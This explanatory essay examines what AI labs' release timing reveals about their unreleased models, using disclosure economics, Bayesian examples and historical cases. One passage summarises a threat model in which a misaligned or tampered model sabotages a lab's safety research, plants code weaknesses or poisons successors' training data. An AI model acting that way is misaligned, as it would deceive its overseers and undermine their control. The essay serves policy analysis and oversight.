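# What an AI lab's release pace reveals about its unreleased capabilities

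## What can outsiders see of an AI lab's progress, and what stays hidden?

AI labs are companies that develop large AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each releases new models every few weeks or months. Outsiders can see the release dates but little of the work that happens between them. Analysts, officials and rival companies therefore try to infer from the pace of releases what a lab has not released. For example, they ask what half a year without a release, or four products in a month, implies about the lab's unreleased models.

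A lab's release cadence is how often it puts out new models or products and how evenly it spaces them. An unreleased model is one that exists inside a lab but that the public cannot use. How much outsiders can learn about unreleased models from the cadence depends on what a lab does with a model before releasing it, and on which of those steps leave evidence that outsiders can find.

### From training run to public release

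Training a model starts with pretraining, in which the lab runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network until the network predicts the data well. This typically takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders can see some of the inputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2026 that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs (Google's AI chips) had doubled in one quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Outsiders can use that estimate to judge fairly well how much computing capacity is coming, but not which model the chips will train, or when. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the business secrets that a lab might fear revealing.

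Outsiders may not know how much compute a training run used even after the model is released. After one outside writer published a piece, Anthropic got in touch to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note on the blog of Willison (2025), a software developer. In a 2026 dataset, Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute "Speculative" and gives no estimate for GPT-5.5.

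Next comes post-training, in which the lab trains the raw network further on worked examples, judgements of its answers, and practice tasks whose results a program can check. This stage is probably the hardest to see from outside, and what little is known comes from anecdotes or the labs' own later accounts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An employee of a frontier lab described how internal AI tools had helped to build about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made unaided. A lab may also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. It may then release only the smaller model, so the best public model may not be the best one the lab has trained.

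At some point a lab's staff begin to use a new model for their own coding, research or evaluation. In the broad sense, such use counts as internal deployment whether or not the public also has the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, reserving the term for systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues deliberately reject that restriction because a model that helps to generate training data or maintain a lab's core infrastructure keeps doing so after its public launch, when the narrow definition would no longer cover it.

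Toner and colleagues found that researchers at the labs often start using new models before the public can. Anthropic said its staff had used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as further apparent cases. Release lag is the time between a model first being usable inside the lab and its becoming available to the public. Outsiders know the release date, but they seldom know when the lag began because nothing visible outside the lab marks the start of internal use.

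Safety testing overlaps with internal use. The lab measures whether the model can do dangerous things, such as writing working attacks on software, and sometimes brings in government institutes or independent evaluators, who may not be free to share what they learn. The public usually gets the results with the release. On its page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such pages can also help date a model's testing. OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws dated June to August 2026, so it must have been testing Astra in August or later.

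A lab may then choose a limited release, giving access only to selected partners, customers or officials. It may also announce a model that few people can use. Outsiders can learn a good deal at this stage. For example, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it, including a large improvement in its ability to attack software. An announcement also lets outsiders calculate a minimum release lag. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, so some version of o3 existed at least 117 days before the public could use it. The dates don't show how long it had existed before December.

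After a general release, anyone who pays (or in some cases anyone at all) can use and test the model. Within days, outsiders can record its release date, its price and a set of benchmark scores.

After a release, a long wait for the next one can have two very different causes that can look the same from outside. The lab may be withholding, which means choosing not to release a model that works well enough to be released, or stagnating, which means its internal capability gains have really slowed. The two differ in the internal–public gap, the difference in capability between a lab's best unreleased model and its best public one. Withholding tends to widen this gap, while a stagnating lab has little that the public lacks.

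### A scale for the public half

Measuring that gap would take a common scale for capability. The most widely useful one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which merges results from many tests of AI models; Epoch AI counted 41 of them in June 2026. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* sets out, borrows from school examinations, where statisticians have long needed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark, as Epoch AI writes it, is

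score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Fitting all the known scores at once yields the values of C, which are the ECI scores after rescaling. Epoch AI fixed the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI found that the best public score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its data, as of 1 September 2026, also show that release dates and capability are only loosely related. The table tracks OpenAI's flagship model, which is its most capable line, and excludes smaller models and specialised versions.

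| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 |

The model released after the longest gap in the table scored no higher than its predecessor, while the one released after the shortest gap scored almost four points higher. The gaps also depend on which models one counts. Including GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, would split the 84-day gap into gaps of 56 and 28 days.

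The index's scores shift as Epoch AI adds data and refits the model, and in November 2026 it also changed the statistical method, so differences of a point or so between editions mean little. A single score also hides how a model's abilities vary by area. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra first overall with 166, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it by three points on software. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two top-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

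The main problem with using ECI scores to judge a lab's unreleased models is that outsiders cannot run benchmarks on models they cannot use. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, so the index covers only released models unless the lab publishes results for unreleased ones itself.

### Why anyone watches the dates

Unreleased models matter to more than investors because labs use their best models to help build the next ones. A new model writes experiment code, filters training data and grades the answers of models still in training. If this helps enough, the successor is ready sooner, and staff can use it the same way. None of this requires a public release, so a lab could in principle repeat this cycle several times while the public saw one new model or none.

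Toner and colleagues report that the workshop participants with strong views disagreed about how powerful the loop is in practice. One group expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, while another expected slower gains and an early plateau. The participants still broadly agreed that a runaway version is possible, and that it could proceed in secret with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act in the outside world. Stix and colleagues add a commercial concern. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the lab furthest ahead gains the most from using its model internally, and it may come to prefer that to selling access.

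Hidden progress is a safety problem partly because much of the outside scrutiny a model gets depends on its release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use sits upstream of the public product. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model with bad aims, or one that an attacker has tampered with, could skew a lab's safety research, plant weaknesses in its code or poison the training data of later models. A model might already contain the damage when it is released. Faster hidden progress would also leave outsiders less time to notice a dangerous ability and prepare for it.

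Regulators can see little more than the public. They need information to know what to ask about, but they may never get it unless they ask. Laws such as California's SB 53 have started to require some private reporting on internal use, but most of what outsiders know still comes from patchy, voluntary disclosure. Release dates, at least, exist for every lab and are free to collect.

### What researchers expect labs to do

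In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether a lab with a model that could speed up AI research would keep it to itself. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

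Twenty participants clearly addressed whether labs would keep research-capable models internal or deploy them publicly. Ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was competition, because a lab that sells a tool for doing AI research helps its rivals. Scarce computing power came up in 10 interviews. Chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, and one former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. The danger of the capability spreading, including through distillation by others, came up in six. One PhD student expected labs to hold back the large model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it, so the public would see regular releases but not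 the original model.

The most common argument for releasing models was money, which also came up in ten interviews. Labs have to raise enormous sums, and investors want to see revenue. "Holding a model back is expensive," a startup founder said. In seven interviews, participants said the government might not let a company keep such a system to itself (one frontier-lab researcher predicted an FBI raid). Some participants thought that company culture would favour openness, or that a lab lacks the expertise to exploit its model in every industry and would do better to sell it. A few doubted that labs could keep the secret, given how often staff change employers.

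These expectations come from a small, non-random sample, and they are not evidence that any lab was withholding such a model in 2025. The counts are also less reliable than they look, because Claude, an AI model, sorted the interviews into positions and one author alone coded the reasons. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting labs or governments to reserve advanced coding or research systems increasingly for internal use. That wording is looser, since a lab can reserve more for itself and still release a lot, but Field and colleagues do not explain how the two figures relate.

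The reasons are more useful than the tally because each would affect release dates differently. Competition and scarce chips could lengthen the gaps between a lab's releases even as its models improved. The need for revenue could keep releases coming even if the lab held back its best model. A slowdown could therefore mean that the lab is withholding something, that its progress has stalled, or that the next model is late. Unusually fast releases could mean that AI is doing much of the engineering, or that the lab has more people, has more money, or is making smaller releases.

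## How much can a gap between releases prove?

A gap between releases supports an explanation only if that explanation made the gap more likely than the alternatives did. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a stalled lab would go six months without a release 60% of the time, and a lab with only routine delays would do so 15% of the time. A six-month gap then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of stagnation. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities,

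odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

so the gap takes someone who began at even odds to 4 to 1, and someone who began at 1 to 20 only to 1 to 5. A ratio of 1 moves nobody. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls an observation neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, since it leaves everyone's beliefs where they were.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real lab. An outsider starts with a probability of 0.15 that a lab is withholding a strong model, 0.25 that it is stagnating, and 0.60 that any gap will be an ordinary delay. The lab releases nothing for six months and later gives some partners access to a new model.

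| | Withheld strong model | Stagnation | Ordinary delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a six-month silence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Probability after the silence | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Chance of a limited release | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability after both | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The outsider updates on the silence by multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the chance of silence under that explanation, which gives 0.075, 0.150 and 0.090. Dividing each product by their total, 0.315, makes the probabilities add up to one again, apart from rounding.

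The silence halves the probability of ordinary delay but hardly separates withholding from stagnation, because the likelihood ratio between them is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Stagnation ends up more probable than withholding mostly because it was more probable to begin with. A second outsider who began with 0.25 for withholding and 0.15 for stagnation would raise them to about 0.41 and 0.30. After the same silence, the two outsiders would favour different explanations, each more confidently than before.

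The limited release is much stronger evidence. It is 12 times as likely under withholding as under stagnation, because a stalled lab has little to show its partners. But the result is sensitive to the figure for ordinary delay. Labs also give partners early access before routine launches, and if this lab did so in 40% of ordinary delays instead of 10%, the final probabilities would be about 0.51 for withholding and 0.41 for delay. The figures in the fourth row also have to be probabilities *given* that six silent months have already passed. Otherwise, an outsider could count the same evidence twice.

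Some theoretical work supports expecting a limited release from a lab with a dangerous model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a lab whose new system would help both attackers and defenders of software. Equal access speeds up attackers more, because defenders have to build and test a patch while attackers only have to turn the flaw into a weapon. Giving defenders the system first offsets this, and it was the lab's best choice in 80–95% of simulated cases. Those cases rest on estimates drawn from language models and cover only systems with this kind of dual use, so they do not give a figure for labs in general.

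A lab can also announce a model while limiting access to it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts how Anthropic paired its announcement of Mythos on 7 April 2026 with restricted access and Project Glasswing, an effort to help defenders patch flaws the model had found in widely used software. After that, outsiders did not need release dates to know that a strong unreleased model existed.

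### When silence should count as bad news

The example treats the chance of silence as fixed, but a lab chooses whether to speak. Economists have studied this choice since around 1980, mostly for companies deciding what to tell customers or investors. Their basic result is that listeners should treat silence as very bad news.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why a seller's silence can be revealing. A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, the seller knows the number, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. If the box has no label, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". For the same reason, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Every seller with any apples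 therefore does best by revealing the true number. Economists call this process unravelling. It works even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again, the case Grossman chose because the temptation to mislead is greatest there.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Readers can fairly make the same assumption about a lab's launch page that shows eight benchmark results out of the dozens available.

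Companies disclose less than this theory predicts. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research on nutrition labels which found that makers of healthier products tend to disclose voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often do not. Sellers also delay bad news, bury it or make it hard to understand. Two changes to Grossman's assumptions can explain much of this lack of disclosure.

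The simpler change is to assume that disclosure costs the seller money, usually mainly because competitors learn something they can use. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) reviews the models that followed Verrecchia's 1983 paper on this. Suppose that every number of apples is equally likely and that labelling a box costs the seller the price of 10 apples. A seller who labels a box of 20 is left with the value of 10. If everyone with fewer than 20 leaves their boxes unlabelled, those boxes contain 10 apples on average, so buyers will pay for 10. The seller with 20 therefore does equally well either way, and only sellers with more than 20 gain by labelling. An unlabelled box is still bad news, but buyers can now infer only that it holds fewer than 20 apples, not that it is empty. Doubling the labelling cost would double this cut-off.

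Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also keep quiet about things that competitors could not use, such as their own earnings forecasts. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether the manager has any news. Suppose that labels are free again, but a quarter of the sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove it. The cut-off for labelling is now about 33 apples. Half of the silent sellers have not counted, and their boxes average 50 apples. The other half have counted fewer than 33, and their boxes average about 17. An unlabelled box therefore holds about 33 apples on average, so a seller who has counted 30 does better by leaving the box unlabelled and passing for someone who hasn't counted.

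### Why the rule fits AI labs badly

Dye's kind of doubt applies strongly to AI labs, because outsiders seldom know when a model becomes usable inside one. Just after a release, a lab may well have nothing new, so its silence is little evidence either way. As months pass, the lab is more likely to have finished a training run and learned the result. Its silence should then count more heavily against it, unless it has another reason to stay quiet.

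Grossman's seller can also prove a claim at no cost, which a lab cannot easily do for an unreleased model. Outsiders can't check the benchmark scores the lab publishes, and no third party can verify a remark that the next model is astonishing, just as none can verify Grossman's example of a claim that a product will "make the buyer happy". Giving partners access solves part of this problem, because they can test the model themselves.

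The bigger difficulty is that a lab may not want to look as capable as it is. Grossman and Milgrom assume that the seller always gains when the audience thinks better of the product. Investors and customers may reward a lab for impressive news, but it can also draw attention from attackers and governments or prompt rivals to speed up. If these drawbacks are much greater for the best news, the most capable labs may stay silent too.

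In the apple example, suppose labelling still costs 10 apples, but anyone who reveals more than 80 apples loses 80 apples' worth to competitors. Sellers with more than 80 now stay silent. This raises the average value of unlabelled boxes, so more of the ordinary sellers stay silent too, and the cut-off rises from 20 to about 54. Only sellers with about 54 to 80 apples label their boxes. An unlabelled box now holds about 44 apples on average instead of 10, and about 27% of the silent sellers have more than 80, so a buyer who still assumed the worst would often be badly wrong.

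Ding's model applies a similar idea to AI labs. One lab has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may take it as a sign that the lab is ahead and bring forward its own research. In the equilibrium Ding studies, the lab issues a warning with probability

(b − Kx) / C

where b is the benefit of warning, x is the chance that the rival speeds up, K is what the lab loses if it does, and C is the highest possible cost of preparing the report. Ding assumes that K is larger for a lab with a valuable lead. For example, with b = 2.3, x = 0.5 and C = 10, a less advanced lab with K = 1 would issue a warning 18% of the time, while an advanced lab with K = 3 would do so only 8% of the time.

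Ding's assumptions imply that a warning still raises the probability that its sender is ahead, so silence must lower it slightly. Many labs in the model are silent because they have found nothing dangerous, and those labs are less likely to be advanced. But the model undermines Grossman's inference that a silent lab has the worst possible news.

It is unclear how much labs react to their rivals. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is a clear case of a lab changing its plans on news of someone else's progress. But Ding also says public records cannot establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

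Competition does not always produce silence, either. In one of Verrecchia's examples, a firm that reveals strong demand leads its competitor to produce more, which reduces the firm's own revenue. The firm discloses everything anyway, because better news still means more revenue and investors would assume the worst if it kept quiet. Yet it would earn more on average if it could commit in advance never to disclose. A lab's standing policy of not discussing unreleased models could serve as such a commitment. If the lab really follows the policy whatever its results, its refusal to comment is neutral in Milgrom's sense, and outsiders learn something only when it departs from the policy.

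### Reading a late disclosure

These models mostly treat disclosure as a single decision, but a lab can also delay it. Verrecchia points out that the harm from telling competitors something may fade with time, which gives a firm a reason to delay news that it will eventually have to publish. Similarly, keeping a lab's lead secret is no longer useful once rivals have caught up. Charnock and colleagues use a similar idea when they suggest that labs could tell auditors and regulators about sensitive internal models first and the public after a short delay.

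*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) shows that investors can value a company more highly when it discloses later. In the paper's model, a manager may learn up to two facts about a company over two periods and can reveal or withhold each one. When the manager has revealed only one fact by the end, investors value the company more highly if that fact came out in the second period than if it came out in the first.

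Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) explain in an earlier draft that the reason lies in what investors conclude about the other fact, which the manager may be hiding or may never have learned. Silence in the first period rules out some of the cases in which the manager knew it from the start, because a manager with a good enough fact would have revealed it then. By the end, the manager would have revealed anything better than the average of the cases that remain possible, so the cases newly ruled out by the early silence are all below that average, and removing them raises it.

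This is a useful warning against treating lateness as a bad sign in itself, but it doesn't apply directly to labs. In the model, when the manager learns something is unrelated to how good the news is. In AI development the two are often connected. A delay can come from a failed training run that makes the AI model worse, or from a longer run that makes it better.

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, found that bad market news can prompt firms to disclose immediately, while good market news slows them down. By analogy, a rival's impressive launch lowers investors' expectations of a lab, which gives the lab more reason to show anything good it has. Continued silence after such a launch would be somewhat stronger evidence of stagnation than silence in a quiet month, unless the lab has some other reason to hold a model back.

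Rumours complicate this further. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (2024), Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer add an outside news source that may be inaccurate. Its accuracy is linked to whether the manager knows anything. In their model, no fixed rule for when the manager speaks is stable. So an outsider who hears a leak about a lab and then sees no announcement can't treat the silence as a simple denial or confirmation.

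### Flerov and the missing fission papers

An outsider once learned a great deal from a gap in publication. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission, searched the scientific journals for work on fission. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that those countries had made the subject secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

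Flerov knew the normal flow of papers. In February 1941, another Soviet physicist had based a proposal for military work on "numerous recent research papers", most of them from abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Their many authors worked in several countries and did not normally coordinate what they published, so when they all stopped publishing at about the same time, something had to be affecting them all.

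To illustrate how strong this evidence was, suppose foreign physicists had been publishing two fission papers a month, independently and at random. We would expect 48 papers over two years, and the probability of seeing none would be e^(−48), or less than one in a billion billion, so coincidence could not explain the silence. The war might have moved physicists to other work, but that alone would hardly have stopped all publication on such an important new subject. Secrecy explained the silence much better, so the likelihood ratio in favor of secrecy was very large.

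Flerov was already pressing for the Soviet work to resume when he gave a seminar in Kazan in December 1941. The Kremlin also had other sources. Soviet intelligence had reported large British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* credits his letters with helping to bring about the Soviet decision, based on later recollections by Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of science at the State Defence Committee. Because spies were reporting the same thing, it is hard to tell how much the missing papers mattered.

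The silence was good evidence that governments were hiding fission research, but not of how far the research had got. Germany's physicists were publishing as little about fission as America's, yet Germany never built a bomb.

A single lab's release gap is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's flagship releases between August 2025 and July 2026 came 67 days apart on average. If releases arrived at random at that rate, the wait for the next one would exceed six months about 7% of the time. Across five labs with the same rate, chance alone would produce nearly two such gaps a year. Real releases are probably more regular than random ones, since labs plan them, but OpenAI's five intervals are too few to estimate how regular they are with any confidence.

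The releases also all depend on one company. A chip shortage, a failed training run or a change of plan can stop them without affecting anyone else, whereas no ordinary setback could have stopped physicists in three countries from publishing. Flerov also only had to work out whether a hidden effort existed. Everyone already knows that AI labs have unreleased models, so an outsider has to judge how good they are. Flerov could not have judged how advanced the hidden effort was from the missing papers either. A closer parallel to his evidence would be several competing labs that all stopped publishing on the same research topic within a few months.

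## How long have labs kept working models back, and why?

Labs have kept working models from the public for a few weeks to about a year. For most of the long delays, outsiders learned the length only after the delay had ended, through a leak or the lab's own account. The second column of the table gives the earliest date with evidence of the model, so some of the delays may have been longer.

| Model | Earliest evidence | General release | Lag | Stated reason |
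|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Trained in spring 2022 | March 2023 | 9–12 months | Safety research, fear of a race |
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Safety work, fear of a race |
| o1 | Method existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | None given |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal score in July 2025 | Unclear | Months | Experimental model |
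| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use on 24 February 2026 | None | 42 days to partner access | Danger of cyberattacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited preview in late June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | About 2 weeks from preview | US government request |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | With selected users by 28 October 2026 | Limited at first | Unclear | Unclear |

### The long delays of 2022 to 2025

The first Claude probably had the longest lag between training and release. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023 that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that an early Claude existed before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Anthropic held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Both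 accounts place the model before ChatGPT, but both were given after ChatGPT's success, and the public never had the 2022 model to test, so it is hard to judge how good a product Anthropic gave up.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it in March 2023. Before the release, it recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and retrained the model in response. The launch version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. It was also better at solving some problems than the early versions that outside testers had used, and it could handle longer texts. Some of the seven months therefore went into finishing the product rather than withholding a finished one, and the report does not give enough detail to separate the two. The public also waited less than seven months,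 because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 since February.

OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work partly because of the risk of a race between labs. It had hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect the pace of AI development elsewhere. They predicted that the launch would speed up that development less if OpenAI waited another six months. OpenAI launched anyway, describing the decision as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from real use.

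The lag for o1, OpenAI's first public model trained to reason at length before answering, is less certain. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts it at ten months. It counts from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. But Q* may have been only a method or an early result then, so staff may not have had a usable o1 for the full ten months.

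With the olympiad model, unlike the previous case, outsiders knew what it could do while it was still inside the lab. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A few weeks later it released GPT-5. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, stress that the medal-winning model was not GPT-5 and would stay inside OpenAI for months. But Field and colleagues describe the medal-winning model as a version of GPT-5. A lab can move an experimental model's methods into later products without telling anyone, so it is hard to settle such disagreements or say when the lag ended.

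### Misuse and the fear of a race

Mythos Preview is the best example of a lab holding back a model because others might misuse it. In Anthropic's tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives these abilities as the main reason Anthropic did not make it generally available. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction, so an outsider could not have predicted it from those rules.

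Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic arranged a 24-hour review, its first such review, of whether using the model internally might damage the company's systems. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026. Selected partners got access 42 days later, on 7 April, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

Delaying a release to give defenders time leaves an unusually clear trace, because defenders can use that time only if the lab tells at least some of them what is coming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Software makers have to ship patches to fix such flaws, and anyone can count the patches, so the defenders' work is partly visible too.

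In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a lab initially withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019 and published the full version that November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of general caution about an unfamiliar technology, whereas Anthropic was concerned about a specific danger. His claim holds only for announced models, since Anthropic also withheld its first Claude from the public in 2022.

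That earlier case shows that a lab behaves differently when it fears a race, because it then has reason to stay silent, like the labs in Ding's model. In 2022 Anthropic published research on a conversational assistant but sold no product, and readers of those papers could not have known that it could build a commercial chatbot.

Anthropic also explained that it eventually released Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A lab that follows such a rule will tend to look level with its rivals or slightly behind them, however far ahead its unreleased models are, and its release dates will depend on theirs. Someone who saw it launch a merely competitive model soon after a rival's success might conclude that it had been struggling to catch up.

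Labs can also withhold part of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two forms of one new model, both released on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model can do. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, was for a small number of trusted partners. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Testing Fable 5 on hacking tasks would therefore mostly have measured Opus 4.8, which scored far lower than Mythos 5. The release date shows when the public got the new model's general abilities, but it doesn't show anything about the abilities behind the filter.

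Filters like these let a lab release a dangerous model sooner, but only if the lab trusts them. When Anthropic judged in November 2026 that its misuse filters needed improvement, it paused general release of new frontier models.

### Government pressure

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. The order arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

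The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

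The government's motive is disputed. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties the ban to security concerns. A commentary in the newsletter Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suggests that officials were not very alarmed by the model and were continuing a feud with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. The order's lack of detail fits that reading, but the government soon slowed down a rival too, which the feud would not explain.

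In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed but still published some of the model's test results. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

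Both steps came soon after an executive order in early June that set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary only in name. It also says the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore know that part of a lab's delay may come from the government, but not which models are covered or what a lab must do to pass.

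So far, government pressure has been easy to see when it affected a model the public already had or was about to get. A lab that loses a product overnight has to tell its customers why. Quiet pressure at an earlier stage could look like any other delay. Release dates can also hide a withdrawal. A list of them shows that Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but not that it then became unavailable for nearly three weeks.

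Unlike the other reasons for withholding, the June order restricted internal use as well as public access, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A lab that withholds a model by choice can keep using it to build the next one, but if a government bars some of its staff from using the model, the lab's internal progress may slow too.

### Cost, copying and private research

A lab may be unable to offer a working model to everyone because doing so would be too expensive or because it has too few suitable chips. In the best documented example from 2026, a minor one, OpenAI planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. It said that only selected customers would get this fast version at first, while it expanded capacity. It didn't need to hold back the ordinary version, which it priced at $30 per million tokens of output, five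 times as much as Luna, the smallest model in the same family.

When a model is expensive to run, labs usually charge high prices, limit usage or set up waiting lists. With these options, a lab seldom has to hide a model completely, so cost is a weak explanation for total silence. It better explains why a lab would release small models regularly and its largest one late or never.

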